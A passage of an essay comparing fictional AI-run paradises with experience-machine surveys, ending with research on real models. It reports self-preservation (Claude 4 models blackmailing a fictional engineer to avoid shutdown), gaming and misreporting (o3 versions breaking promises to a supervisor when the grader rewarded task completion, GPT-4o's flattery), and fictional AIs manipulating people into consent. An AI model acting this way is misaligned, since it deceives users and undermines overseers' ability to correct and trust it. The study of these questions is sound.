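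Kelly seems to be hedging. Her body is buried beside her husband, Richard, and their daughter, while her mind is uploaded to San Junipero to be with Yorkie. This is a poor compromise if Richard's example meant that a family should share the same fate, but she has kept to his example if it meant that she shouldn't forget them.

The missing scene makes it hard to judge how freely Kelly chose. One of Reactor's readers half expected to learn that she worked for the company, enticing people to sign up before moving on to the next target. Celest-AI would have used her that way. In the episode, nobody from TCKR contacts Kelly, and she decides away from Yorkie, after showing that she can say no. But Yorkie's move was permanent, and Kelly had little time to decide on her own. She could keep Yorkie only by following her or by visiting for five hours a week until her own death.

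### What Brooker and his colleagues have said

Charlie Brooker first planned to end the story in the hospital, where the old Kelly kisses Yorkie on the forehead. According to *The Oral History of San Junipero* (Brooker, Jones and Arnopp, 2018), he was enjoying himself and kept writing, then thought of the euthanasia and gave Kelly her long marriage. So the question of whether to stay forever entered the story only after he had written past his planned ending.

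Brooker has defended the ending as a happy one, calling it "a deliberately triumphant ending". When fans suggested that the Kelly in the last scene was a fake, he replied that the scene is what it appears to be and that the couple have the happiest ending imaginable. Splinter's *In Black Mirror's San Junipero, heaven is a queer, feminine place* reports that one interview quoted him as saying that technology ruins the two women, and that he corrected this on Twitter. At the Edinburgh TV Festival in 2025, he was still describing the episode as an experiment in optimism. Popverse's *Black Mirror's Charlie Brooker recalls challenging himself to dive into new territory* reports that he said there that writing only bleak endings would have been predictable and would have bored him.

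His colleagues are more cautious. Annabel Jones, the executive producer, thinks the women are "happy for now" and that Kelly's question about what forever means remains. The director, Owen Harris, sides with Richard and worries that he would end up in the Quagmire. The Express Tribune reports that Harris confirmed the couple do spend eternity together, but called the ending bittersweet.

These statements don't really conflict. As the writer, Brooker can decide whether Kelly is in the car with Yorkie at the end, but not whether she will be glad of it in ten thousand years, which he doesn't try to show.

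### Second chances

Many critics share Brooker's view. The Ringer's *What If Phones, But Happy* (2016) makes their best argument, which is that the couple get a love story only because of the technology. Without it, Yorkie would have had 21 years of hiding and then a hospital bed. Kotaku Australia sees Yorkie's simple wish to be herself as an answer to Kelly's cynicism. Donald thought it mattered that a series known for cruelty had given two women a romance without a tragedy, because television so often kills off gay characters.

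Yorkie also has less reason than others to be bored. As Reactor observes, Kelly and most of the visitors are there for nostalgia, while Yorkie never lived through any of these years as a healthy adult. Experiences that the others are repeating are new to her, which might keep her interested for decades, though not forever.

### The case against

Haylock (2019), in *The Curse of San Junipero*, is much more hostile. He says the lovers plug themselves into the "Experience Machine", the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device for supplying any experience a person might want, and calls the servers a digital necropolis. Brooker makes nearly the same joke with one of the arcade games in the background, *The House of the Dead*, which he has said is essentially what San Junipero is.

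The comparison with Nozick's experience machine fits San Junipero's beach better than it fits Yorkie and Kelly's marriage. The sea is unreal, but if uploading works, the person beside Yorkie really is Kelly, who can get bored with her, argue with her or leave. Kelly is independent in this way because TCKR didn't create her to suit Yorkie, whereas Celest-AI designed Butterscotch for David.

If uploading only copies people, the ending is much sadder. Crain (2018), in *Black Mirror*, suspects that the residents are copies and asks whether one copy is just carrying on a love affair with another. When a reader objected that nobody would choose to be copied and then die, Crain answered that he couldn't see what it would mean to transfer a consciousness.

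People can reasonably take different risks on whether they would really wake up in San Junipero, depending on how much life they have left. Suppose it offers 100 good years to anyone who does. A woman with six months to live gains on average if the chance of waking up is better than one in 200. A healthy person of 30, with fifty good years ahead, needs a chance better than one in two. Kelly and Yorkie have little life left to lose if they are wrong, and the legal checks are there for people like the 30-year-old.

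Crain's deepest objection would apply even if uploading worked perfectly. It comes from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who thought that people mostly live as others expect them to, and can begin to live as themselves only by facing the fact that they will die. Residents can delete themselves, but Crain argues that this doesn't help, because Heidegger's point depends on death being unavoidable. Crain thinks love needs an end for similar reasons. Kelly and Yorkie have had about three dates, and he asks whether it will take ten years or a million for them to tire of each other. In the long run, he expects their paradise to become a digital hell, or at least purgatory.

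He may be wrong about the facts, because the residents do have to die. Their minds run on machines in a building, and no building, company or power supply has lasted forever. Like everybody else, they don't know when they will die. But they have lost the rough timetable of an ordinary life, in which someone of eighty knows that she can't put things off much longer.

Crain's point about love is harder to answer, but it doesn't make San Junipero a failure. Many good marriages would turn bad after a million years, and we don't think less of them for it. If Kelly and Yorkie get sick of each other, they can separate and meet other people in the town. Crain also allows that love, as well as death, might let someone live authentically, and he gives Yorkie as his example.

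*Queer Futures* raises a different problem and calls the town an ableist utopia. Everyone there is young and able to walk, in a world made from the residents' combined memories. This seems to suit Yorkie, who leaves her glasses on the beach when she moves in. But someone who was happy in a wheelchair might feel that the designers had decided what a perfect body was without asking her.

### What choosing repairs

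Richard refuses permanent residence in San Junipero, Yorkie can't wait for it, and Kelly refuses and then accepts. An AI that applied one rule to everybody would have wronged at least one of them. Suppose that permanent residence is worth +10 to Yorkie, +2 to Kelly by the end, and −8 to Richard, who would spend it thinking about his daughter. Sending all three gives a total of 4, compared with 0 if nobody can go. Letting each of them decide gives 12. Celest-AI would have tried to raise the total from 4 to 12 by changing Richard.

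This advantage depends on people judging their own lives correctly. Kelly gave two opposite answers within what must have been a short time, so at least one was probably a mistake. If it was the second, she can only correct it by deleting herself. Choosing for herself protects her from other people's idea of a good life, but not from guessing wrong about how she will feel in a century.

Making San Junipero voluntary also does nothing for people who never got to choose. Kelly's daughter died before it existed. One draft of the script included a kindergarten there for children who had died, which Brooker cut because it was too sad. Their parents must have decided for them, having known them for only a few years. A five-year-old can't agree to live forever, and it isn't clear that she could later agree to stop.

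### When the owner wants more money

The last shots of the episode show a robot arm tending rows of blinking modules at TCKR Systems, where the residents' minds are stored. Nobody in the story mentions a price. The blogger Eaton asks who would own a song that a resident wrote, whether the rich get better cars and beach houses, and whether poor people have to work for eternity to pay for their place.

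The television comedy *Upload* (2020–2025), created by Greg Daniels, is largely about such questions. Nathan, a young programmer, agrees in a hospital emergency to let a company upload him to Lakeview, a digital afterlife that looks like an expensive country hotel. His girlfriend, Ingrid, pays for his account, so he depends on her goodwill for nearly everything. The hotel charges extra for small pleasures. Residents who can't afford much live in bare rooms on a lower floor with two gigabytes of data a month, and if they use it up, they freeze until the next month.

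These people chose to upload as well, and many would choose it again, since a few active days a month may be better than none. They suffer because somebody charges for something they can't do without. Computing does cost money, but stopping a mind in the middle of a sentence is also an effective way to sell a more expensive plan.

Brooker returned to the subject in "Common People" (2025), a *Black Mirror* episode he wrote with Bisha K. Ali. Amanda, a teacher, collapses with a brain tumour. While she is unconscious, her husband, Mike, accepts an offer from a company called Rivermind, which replaces the diseased part of her brain with artificial tissue and runs the missing functions from its servers. The operation is free, but the subscription costs $300 a month.

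The terms then get worse. Amanda passes out on the way to the couple's favourite hotel, the Juniper, because it is outside the company's coverage area. A plan with wider coverage costs another $500 a month. On the old plan, she begins reciting advertisements mid-conversation without knowing it, even to the children she teaches. Mike pays for the upgrade by humiliating and hurting himself online for strangers' money. Then the company introduces a still more expensive plan. Eventually Amanda asks Mike to end her life when she is "not there", and he smothers her while she recites another advertisement.

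Rivermind's objective is revenue, and nobody there sets out to hurt Amanda. At first, this objective fits her interests quite well, because the company has to keep her alive to be paid. Her comfort matters to revenue only as long as she might cancel. But cancelling would kill her, so Rivermind can make her much less comfortable before it loses her as a customer.

San Junipero's residents are in the same position. Their right to leave is an important protection against endless misery, but it gives them very little bargaining power. An ordinary customer can take her money to a competitor, while Yorkie could leave only by ceasing to exist. TCKR could double the price, or stop the sea from smelling of salt, and she would probably stay.

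Better contracts could let residents pay in advance into a fund that the company doesn't control, or give them the right to move to another firm's servers, if another firm existed that could host them. Governments could also regulate price rises and bankruptcy. They already decide who may pass over, and unlike the people in Celest-AI's world, they can still inspect the company or take it to court.

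However, someone would have to bring the complaint, and it is unclear from the episode whether the dead can sue. Yorkie's parents are unlikely to sue for her, and her wife is also dead and on the same servers.

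## Whether readers and test subjects would refuse such a paradise

Kelly argued forcefully against San Junipero and then moved in. Readers of *Friendship is Optimal* are just as divided about Equestria. In *MLP*, a long review of the *My Little Pony* cartoon and its fans, the essayist Gwern says they split evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a horrifying dystopia. Gwern describes the typical reaction as being that Equestria would be hell, but better than our world today.

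That is one person's impression of part of the internet, not a poll. TV Tropes adds that some readers had to be told the story was cosmic horror and not wish fulfilment. Iceman may well have meant it as horror, but his intent doesn't settle whether the world he described is bad.

### The case for Equestria and the case against

A commenter on the LessWrong post *A tentative dialogue with a friendly boxed super AGI* would choose Equestria over the world as it is, because it preserves much of what is valuable and most people in it seem satisfied. The commenter doesn't consider it the best possible world, but says choosing it would mean giving up comparatively few things they care about, whereas about 60 million people die every year in the present world. Another reader in the same discussion thinks people should probably aim for something like Equestria, since they are likely to build powerful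 AI anyway and most of the alternatives look worse.

The first objection is that this comparison leaves out everyone else Celest-AI affects. TV Tropes contributors ask how many species and civilisations it has destroyed by the end, and how many more will follow. The Eldraeverse blogger is horrified that Celest-AI creates minds, such as Butterscotch's, to satisfy other minds.

The LessWrong post also calls Equestria dystopic, and its dialogue is meant to show how a more careful AI could still go wrong. A man called B agrees to upload, then hesitates when he learns that the process will destroy his brain. The AI finds a harmless way to scan him. A week later, a copy of B lives blissfully in a simulation, and the AI asks for the original's body because the resources he would use in an ordinary lifetime could give the copy aeons of happiness.

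B refuses. The AI can't touch him without permission, so it reminds him that his earlier self signed up for this and shows him his copy begging him to agree. B orders it to stop persuading him. It obeys, then predicts that another AI, inside the simulation, will put copies of him at risk of harm unless he gives in.

The author thinks the problem is that B has no single set of preferences. The man who signed up, the man in the room and the copy want different things. An instruction to satisfy B's values doesn't specify which of them counts as B, so the AI can side with whichever is easiest to satisfy. The author admits that some readers will side with the copy and see nothing wrong.

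Much of the disagreement about Equestria comes from comparing it with different things. A reader might score extinction at 0, the present world at 40, Equestria at 70 and the best future people could have built at 100. Without changing any of these scores, that reader could call Equestria a wonderful improvement on the present, a narrow escape from extinction or a terrible waste compared with the best future. The commenter who preferred Equestria suggested dropping the words "utopia" and "dystopia" for a similar reason. Counting the aliens, however, could lower Equestria's own score to far below 40.

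### Nozick's experience machine

Philosophers have debated a simpler version of this choice for fifty years. In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate a person's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached. She would choose her experiences in advance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* favors his 1989 version, in which she plugs in for the rest of her life and forgets that she did. Friendly beings from another galaxy supply the machines, and everyone else may have one too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others.

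Nozick argued against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure is good for people in itself. If hedonism is right, the machine offers a better life than most people have. He expected nearly everyone to refuse it, and took that as a sign that people value contact with reality as well as pleasure.

PhilPeople's *Survey Results* from 2020 show that 77 per cent of 1,642 philosophers would not enter the experience machine and 13 per cent would. However, they had learned about the machine from textbooks that present it as the standard refutation of hedonism, so their answers are not independent. The encyclopedia also describes a 2018 study in which Löhr found that philosophers' answers to different versions of the thought experiment were only slightly more consistent than other people's.

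Nozick's machine is a better test of some paradises than of others. It has little to do with Two Rivers, where the humanoids leave people in the real world but take away their freedom. It is closer to Equestria, but lonelier and more deceptive. Residents of Equestria know they have uploaded and live among ponies with minds of their own, so someone could sensibly refuse Nozick's machine and accept Celest-AI's offer.

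### People who are already inside

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse the machine because they don't want to abandon the life they have, whether or not it is real. In a study published in 2010, he reversed the choice. He asked students to imagine learning from a reliable source that they had been living in an experience machine, and that they could now unplug. Different students read different descriptions of the life waiting outside:

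| Life outside the machine | Share who would stay inside |
|---|---|
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| A millionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Not at all like the life they know, with no other details | 59% |

The encyclopedia reports that only 13 per cent chose reality, which is easy to misread because it doesn't mention that choosing reality meant being in prison. A wish to stay out of prison is little evidence of how people feel about machines.

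The Monaco result is more revealing. Leaving offered both wealth and reality, so hedonists and people who value reality should both have chosen it, yet half the students stayed. De Brigard attributed this to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. But only 24 students answered each of the prison and Monaco versions, so a result of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

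Basil Smith objected in 2011 that the students might have had a good reason to stay, since unplugging meant losing everyone they knew. When he asked a more varied group in two countries and stressed that unplugging would mean starting their lives again, 71 per cent chose to stay. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still argues that bias and risk aversion may explain the refusals. He adds that users of Second Life, an online virtual world, find meaning in simulated experiences.

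### What Boris should do

Dan Weijers tried to write a fairer question. In August 2012, he surveyed first-year marketing and philosophy students, giving each one of seven scenarios. He reports in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) that 66 of the 79 students who read Nozick's original version (84 per cent) preferred reality. About a third of those who refused had rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down.

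Another group of students read about a stranger called Boris. Without knowing it, he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for good, and he won't remember choosing. Neither life is more familiar to Boris, and the students have no stake in his life. About 55 per cent of the 77 who answered said he should choose the machine.

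The share in favour of the machine rose from 16 to 55 per cent, but not all of that rise can be attributed to status quo bias. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, breaks it into three steps. Removing distractions from the scenario added 16 points, asking about a stranger added 12, and dividing the stranger's past equally between the machine and reality added another 12. Only the last step isolates the effect of familiarity, although asking about a stranger probably also reduces it.

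In an earlier version of the survey, from 2011, students were told that people in the machine really did make their own decisions, and 75 of 124 (60 per cent) thought that Boris should plug in. In the 2012 version, people in the machine only felt as though they were deciding, and 55 per cent thought he should. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the two surveys don't show that students cared a great deal about whether the decisions were real.

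Boris's machine also offers him a much more enjoyable life. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, removed that advantage by telling 81 people recruited online that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of these, 73 (90 per cent) chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought that life there would be safer or more pleasant.

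The encyclopedia describes the study as badly flawed because participants had no option to answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland reasonably replies that people who saw no difference should have divided roughly evenly between the two boxes. Only eight people ticked the machine, so at most about 16 saw no difference, which still leaves some 65 who preferred reality. In their written explanations, only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

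A more serious limitation is that choosing reality requires no sacrifice in Rowland's version. Even someone who thought there was only a 1 per cent chance that reality mattered should choose it. The result shows that most people give reality some weight, but not how much. Rowland thinks many people value both reality and pleasure, and pleasure more. That would explain why nearly everyone chooses reality when they lose nothing by it, and about half give it up for a far more enjoyable life.

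### When family and friends have gone

In his 2018 experiments, Weijers asked 140 Americans whether they should accept a permanent place in a one-person machine that would supply improved versions of their favourite people but no real company. Of these, 42 per cent thought they should.

He told another 101 people that, whatever they decided, they would never again see their family and friends, who had all accepted machines of their own, though the machine would simulate them. This time, 68 per cent would accept. The machine was no better than before, but people had lost most of their reasons to stay in reality.

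These respondents were in the same position as the last households on the street that Celest-AI was emptying. In Weijers's result, 26% of people gave a different answer once the others had gone, which is a rough measure of the pressure on those who remain. An AI that wanted someone's consent might do better to persuade a close relative first.

Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, asks whether attachment to familiar people is a bias at all. He imagines that everyone else on Earth has vanished, and that the one person left can stay in the real but empty world or enter a machine that simulates the people they loved. He expects most people to choose the machine, though he had not yet surveyed anyone on this, and concludes that Nozick overrated reality. But people may settle for an imitation because the real thing is no longer available, just as a widow who replays her husband's old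 voice messages doesn't think they are as good as having him home.

Weijers also found that people were more likely to accept if they had felt depressed during the past week or were interested in virtual reality. He warned that some of these links may be due to chance, because he had tested many traits without correcting for their number. If the link with depression is real, many of the first people to accept such a machine from an AI would be as unhappy as David was.

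### An AI that asks afterwards

None of these researchers asked whether someone else may put a person in the machine without permission. Weijers and Rowland asked what would be best for Boris, but a reader can believe that something would be better for a man and still object when the humanoids force it on him.

De Brigard's students came closest to the position of the characters in these stories, because they had to imagine that they were already living in a simulation. But he asked them only whether they wanted to leave. Some might have chosen to stay and still objected to having been plugged in.

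His results should still worry anyone who hopes that an AI could act first and seek approval later, because people tend to keep the life they are in, which favours whoever chose it for them. In a town of 100 people who answered as the students did, 16 would volunteer if the AI described Nozick's machine and asked. If it put everyone in overnight and then offered them a life in Monaco, 50 would choose to stay, so acting first would gain it 34 approvals. Some of those people may have discovered that they like the machine, while others may not want to lose their new friends or may simply dislike moving, and the total doesn't distinguish between these reasons. The two figures come from different groups answering different questions, so 34 is only an illustration.

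An AI could also cite status quo bias to dismiss refusals made in advance. Underhill had run his business for years, and the humanoids could have told him that he was clinging to it out of habit. They might have been right. De Brigard and Weijers give reasons to doubt that refusals prove reality is valuable, but they don't show that a refusal stops counting when it comes from habit. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who says no, even if she says it because she is frightened of hospitals.

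The size of the majority also does little to justify imposing the machine on everyone. Even in the version that 68 per cent accepted, an AI that did so would override the wishes of almost a third of them.

### "Utopia, LOL?"

In Jamie Wahls's comic story "Utopia, LOL?", published by Strange Horizons in 2017, an AI called Allocator offers the hero, Charlie, a tour of simulated realities. Charlie is one of the few people in his world who might refuse it. He mumbles "I suppose so", but Allocator's makers forbade it to infer consent, so it waits until he says a plain yes.

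Allocator looks after trillions of people in trillions of simulated universes, and most of these people seem to be having a good time. Charlie's guide, Kit, has been a bird, a demon and a floor tile, and she says being a tile was very good. The physical world bores her because ice cream takes several seconds to appear there and then melts.

Charlie, who was frozen with cancer a very long time ago, screams when he finds he has become a bird. Allocator warns that at least two thirds of its universes would traumatise him. He picks an imitation of Tolkien's Middle-earth, hoping to fight orcs, but spends ten years among perfect elves who just sit around. He comes out wanting to do something useful.

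Kit and Charlie each prefer the kind of world they grew up in, a comic version of De Brigard's result. Their story also shows a gap in the surveys, because everyone who answered them grew up outside the machine. A paradise that most of its first generation would refuse might suit nearly everyone born there. Their approval would be hard to interpret, though, because the AI could have been shaping their tastes since birth.

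Allocator takes advantage of Charlie's discontent by asking him to fly a probe to nearby stars, alone, with a one in five chance that he will never return. People keep having children and copying themselves, so they need more matter for computers, but Allocator's makers forbade it to extend its influence beyond the solar system. Kit realises that Allocator woke Charlie for this and steered him towards the elves so that he would be bored enough to accept. Allocator confirms this, and Charlie agrees to go.

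Charlie's consent is much better than Lars's. He is sober, he knows about the danger and the manipulation, and he could go back to being a bird. But Allocator confesses only after Kit has guessed, and by then the ten years with the elves have had their effect. Perhaps Charlie always wanted to be useful and the elves only reminded him. Allocator could have found out by making the offer on the first day. It has also found a way around the limit on its influence, because a human will do the exploring.

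Kit then notices that few probes are left in the hangar. She has guided many others like Charlie, and each time she has let Allocator seal off the memory so that she can greet the next one with the same delight. She agrees to forget again because she wants people to have the stars. If a newcomer asked her the next morning whether anything was wrong with her world, she would cheerfully and honestly say no.

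### Whether plots need paradises to fail

Even Wahls's friendly universe has a flaw, though a sceptic could reply that there would be no story without one. George Orwell complained in a 1943 essay that writers can hardly describe happiness except as relief from something worse. If so, all fictional paradises, including Lem's comic ones, have to fail whether or not real ones would.

Counting stories about failed paradises may not show whether a real one would fail. If 95 out of 100 published paradises go wrong, that may only mean that editors rejected the pleasant ones. The figure would then be the same whether a real paradise was easy to build or impossible.

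But a plot needs a character with a problem, and that character can live in a good world, so authors who make the paradise itself fail do so by choice. *My Little Pony* ran for nine seasons in a place that Gwern calls a utopia people actually want to live in. Rarity opens several shops, and Fluttershy learns to cope with her social anxiety and founds an animal refuge. Their country suffers from famine, slavery and mind control at various times, but the ponies can do something about their troubles and grow more capable as they go. "San Junipero" gets its plot from the decision to enter, and Wahls gets most of his from one man who doesn't fit in.

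The need for conflict also can't explain why a paradise fails in one way and not another. Iceman could have created conflict with an invasion of dragons, but he wrote a rule about consent that a drunk man can satisfy. Readers can check whether the rule allows this without caring if the ending is happy.

The surveys have an advantage over fiction because their results don't have to serve a plot. But Nozick's question is itself a very short piece of science fiction, and its details affect the answers. The encyclopedia describes a 2018 study in which Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, and the share of people in favour rose from 29 to 53 per cent. This may be partly because the pill changes only how people feel, leaves them in the real world and doesn't involve a tank or electrodes.

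## What the stories can and cannot show about real AI

The number of people who would accept a hypothetical machine changed when a pill replaced the tank in its description. Films and novels may similarly influence what people expect of AI. Yudkowsky complains in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that when he brings up advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing he hears about is *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

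### The fictional-evidence objection

Most people who cite films in discussions of AI treat them more like history than prophecy. Yudkowsky points out that nobody who had seen *The Terminator* hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of its fictional nuclear war. But when he asks people to suppose that someone builds a very smart AI, they object that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if they were talking about a real fourteenth-century Italian city-state.

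People sometimes judge something likely because it comes to mind easily, as films do. Psychologists call this the *availability heuristic*. Yudkowsky admits to a similar mistake. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that brain implants might not make people much cleverer, Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware. He then realised he was treating fictional events as if they had happened.

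An author also has to pick one outcome, whereas a forecaster can assign probabilities to several. Apart from the need for conflict, the choice depends partly on what readers enjoy. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, although this may be much more likely than heroes defeating an army of robots.

Detailed plots are also far less likely than they feel. Yudkowsky treats the world of *The Matrix* as a "100-bit proposition", meaning roughly one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible futures, or about a million trillion trillion. It would take 98 bits of evidence to narrow these down to four. A person who starts by asking whether AIs will put us in pods has skipped nearly all of that narrowing and has probably stopped thinking about the other futures.

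### What a plot can still demonstrate

Yudkowsky published "Failed Utopia #4-2" in 2009, so he must have seen some use in stories about AI. Such stories can sometimes show that a set of instructions allows a disaster, though not how likely one is. Similarly, a software tester who crashes a booking form by typing a negative age has proved that the form is faulty, without knowing how many customers will do the same. Hanna's consent rule has a similar fault because it accepts any spoken or written agreement, including the one Lars gives aloud while drunk. A reader can confirm that the rule allows this even if they find the story implausible.

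A mechanism can be plausible even if the plot around it isn't. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that some powerful AI will one day exploit a badly drawn consent rule. If a story adds five more details, each with a 50 per cent chance of happening given the rest, the chance of the whole plot falls below 1 per cent. An absurd plot is therefore not enough reason to doubt the 30 per cent estimate, but the evidence for that estimate has to come from outside the story.

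A plot is also a less reliable test than a crashed form, because the author decides what the machine does. Prime Intellect may have been wrong to accept Lawrence's rule on changing people's bodies, but nobody can run it again to find out why it did.

Even when a story's reasoning is sound, it shows only that the machine's instructions allow a bad outcome. For that outcome to happen, the machine must also be capable enough to find it and have some reason to choose it. A happy ending proves even less, because instructions that allow one good outcome may also allow many bad ones.

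Some plots also need physics that may not exist. Williams jokes in his notes that people could avoid an accidental Singularity by not building test machines with faster-than-light chips. He thinks real machines will probably be more like the ones in his story "Passages in the Void", which are as friendly as anyone could wish but have limited knowledge and control. In that story, humanity dies out because the machines make one mistake.

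### Iceman and Williams look back

A flaw in Hanna's objective is most relevant to AIs with that kind of objective. In a 2023 essay, Iceman wrote that existing AI systems do not have the explicit objectives that *Friendship is Optimal* assumed.

The way companies make chatbots supports this. They first train a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Later they use *reinforcement learning*, in which a grader, often another program, scores the model's answers and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The finished model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that the training has adjusted, not from a goal that someone typed in. Even its makers can't simply read those numbers to find out what it will try to do.

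Williams came to think that people will discover machine consciousness rather than design it, and that the behaviour of the first conscious machines will emerge from a chaotic system. He doubts that these machines will have even Lawrence's inadequate version of the Three Laws, because their makers will mostly be trying to get them to work at all.

A model without a written objective may still have something like one. *Your AI Hates You*, a newsletter post, summarises research which found that large language models develop consistent preferences as they grow, including valuing some human lives more than others. This makes them somewhat more like Celest-AI than Iceman's point suggests. But a model can give consistent answers when researchers ask it to choose between outcomes and still do very little to bring about the ones it prefers, whereas Celest-AI dismantles planets to pursue its objective.

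### A model that flattered its users

The closest thing these systems have to a written objective is the score that training rewards, which can differ from what people value. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. One of the new training signals was based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

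A thumbs-up is a reasonable sign that an answer was useful, but people also give one when an answer merely pleases them. Suppose someone shows the model a bad business plan, and honest criticism would save her $20,000 that she would lose if the model praised it. If criticism earns a thumbs-up four times in ten and praise earns one eight times in ten, training on the clicks favours praise. The humanoids would have had the same problem if they had judged their service by asking Aurora in the first week.

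Unlike the stories, this case ended with OpenAI going back to the earlier version after users noticed the flattery and complained. The model could not stop this, and there is no sign that it tried.

### Learning to please the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines a less visible problem, in which a model learns to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, even when its makers want something else. Such a model behaves exactly like an honest one as long as the grader rewards honest work.

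To tell the two kinds of model apart, the researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, needed a case where the grader rewards something different from what users prefer. They used a language model to write thousands of fake articles, memos and transcripts, then trained two copies of the model they were testing on opposite versions of these documents. In one version, the grader rewards code with double quotation marks and users prefer single ones. The other version reverses these preferences. If each copy writes the kind of code that the grader rewards in its own documents, the model is following the grader and not the users.

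They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's model o3 from four stages of a training run without safety training. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leaders and against an invented European law. Its behaviour changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

Because quotation marks are a trivial matter, the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. This time the documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse.

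| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw these documents, so the figure of 87 per cent does not show that they taught it to lie. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty had a much larger effect, cutting the rate to 9 per cent. The late version could therefore keep a promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward.

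The public never used these versions of o3, and safety training might have changed the result. The size of the effect also varies between models. When Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests, its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 15 points and 2 points respectively.

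These results resemble the stories in that a measure took the place of what it was supposed to measure, and more training made the problem worse. But Underhill could read the Prime Directive on a shop sign, while Højmark and colleagues had to train 36 altered copies of each version of o3 to learn whose preferences it followed on coding style. Celest-AI does exactly what Hanna wrote, whereas the late version of o3 broke promises that OpenAI wanted it to keep. It may have learned the wrong goal from its training, which is a different failure from faithfully pursuing a badly written one.

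Real models are much easier to correct than Prime Intellect, as the GPT-4o case shows. But Højmark and colleagues warn that if a model that pursues high scores misbehaves, more training may teach it only that graders now punish that behaviour. It would then do well on every test, and its makers would have little idea how it would act when it didn't expect to be graded.

### When the stories become training data

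Yudkowsky warned people against generalising from fiction, but a language model can hardly avoid it, because its training text mixes novels, fan fiction and arguments about both with news and textbooks. A model that learns to predict what an AI character does next may draw on the same pattern when it acts as an AI itself.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes a possible self-fulfilling prophecy. A model trained on the internet's many speculations that powerful AI will be hard to control might learn that powerful AIs misbehave, then act accordingly. The report suggests removing such text from the training data. That might make the model less capable, and it would leave the model ignorant of a subject safety researchers want help with, so the report also suggests training a separate version for them under stricter safeguards.

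Anthropic looked into this because, in tests in 2025, its Claude 4 models and those of other companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, which gave it little guidance for working alone with access to someone's email. They think Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. In one test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

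Researchers then tried giving the model different stories. These were AI-written fiction in which an AI acts according to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations in which the AI sets boundaries or stays calm. The narrator explains what the character is thinking, so the stories include the reasons for its good behaviour.

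A large collection of these stories, together with other documents about the constitution, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. When the researchers added about 12,000 stories to the documents they were already using, misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The improvement from this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the emphasis on calm and healthy boundaries was necessary, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

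Including reasons in the training seems to have helped in their other experiments too. Training Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar tests reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included careful thinking about ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reported the other half of the explanation, that Claude had learned to misbehave from text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. The evidence for this half is weaker, because good stories could help even if bad ones had done no harm, just as aspirin relieves headaches even though a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them.

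Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested both halves in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four small models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the material about AI removed, including passages about villains such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the two models' training and included news articles and research papers as well as science fiction and film plots.

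Each model then answered thousands of questions about what an AI should do in a risky situation, each with one good and one bad option. The questions came in two sets, and the artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set but not the second.

| Training text | Bad choices, familiar situations | Bad choices, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
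| Extra documents about bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good AIs | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, so something in it was probably harmful. But adding documents about bad AIs made little difference, and none in new situations. The web may already contain so many such documents that a few more hardly matter. Choosing at random would produce 50 per cent bad choices, so even the worst model in the table showed no preference for the bad option.

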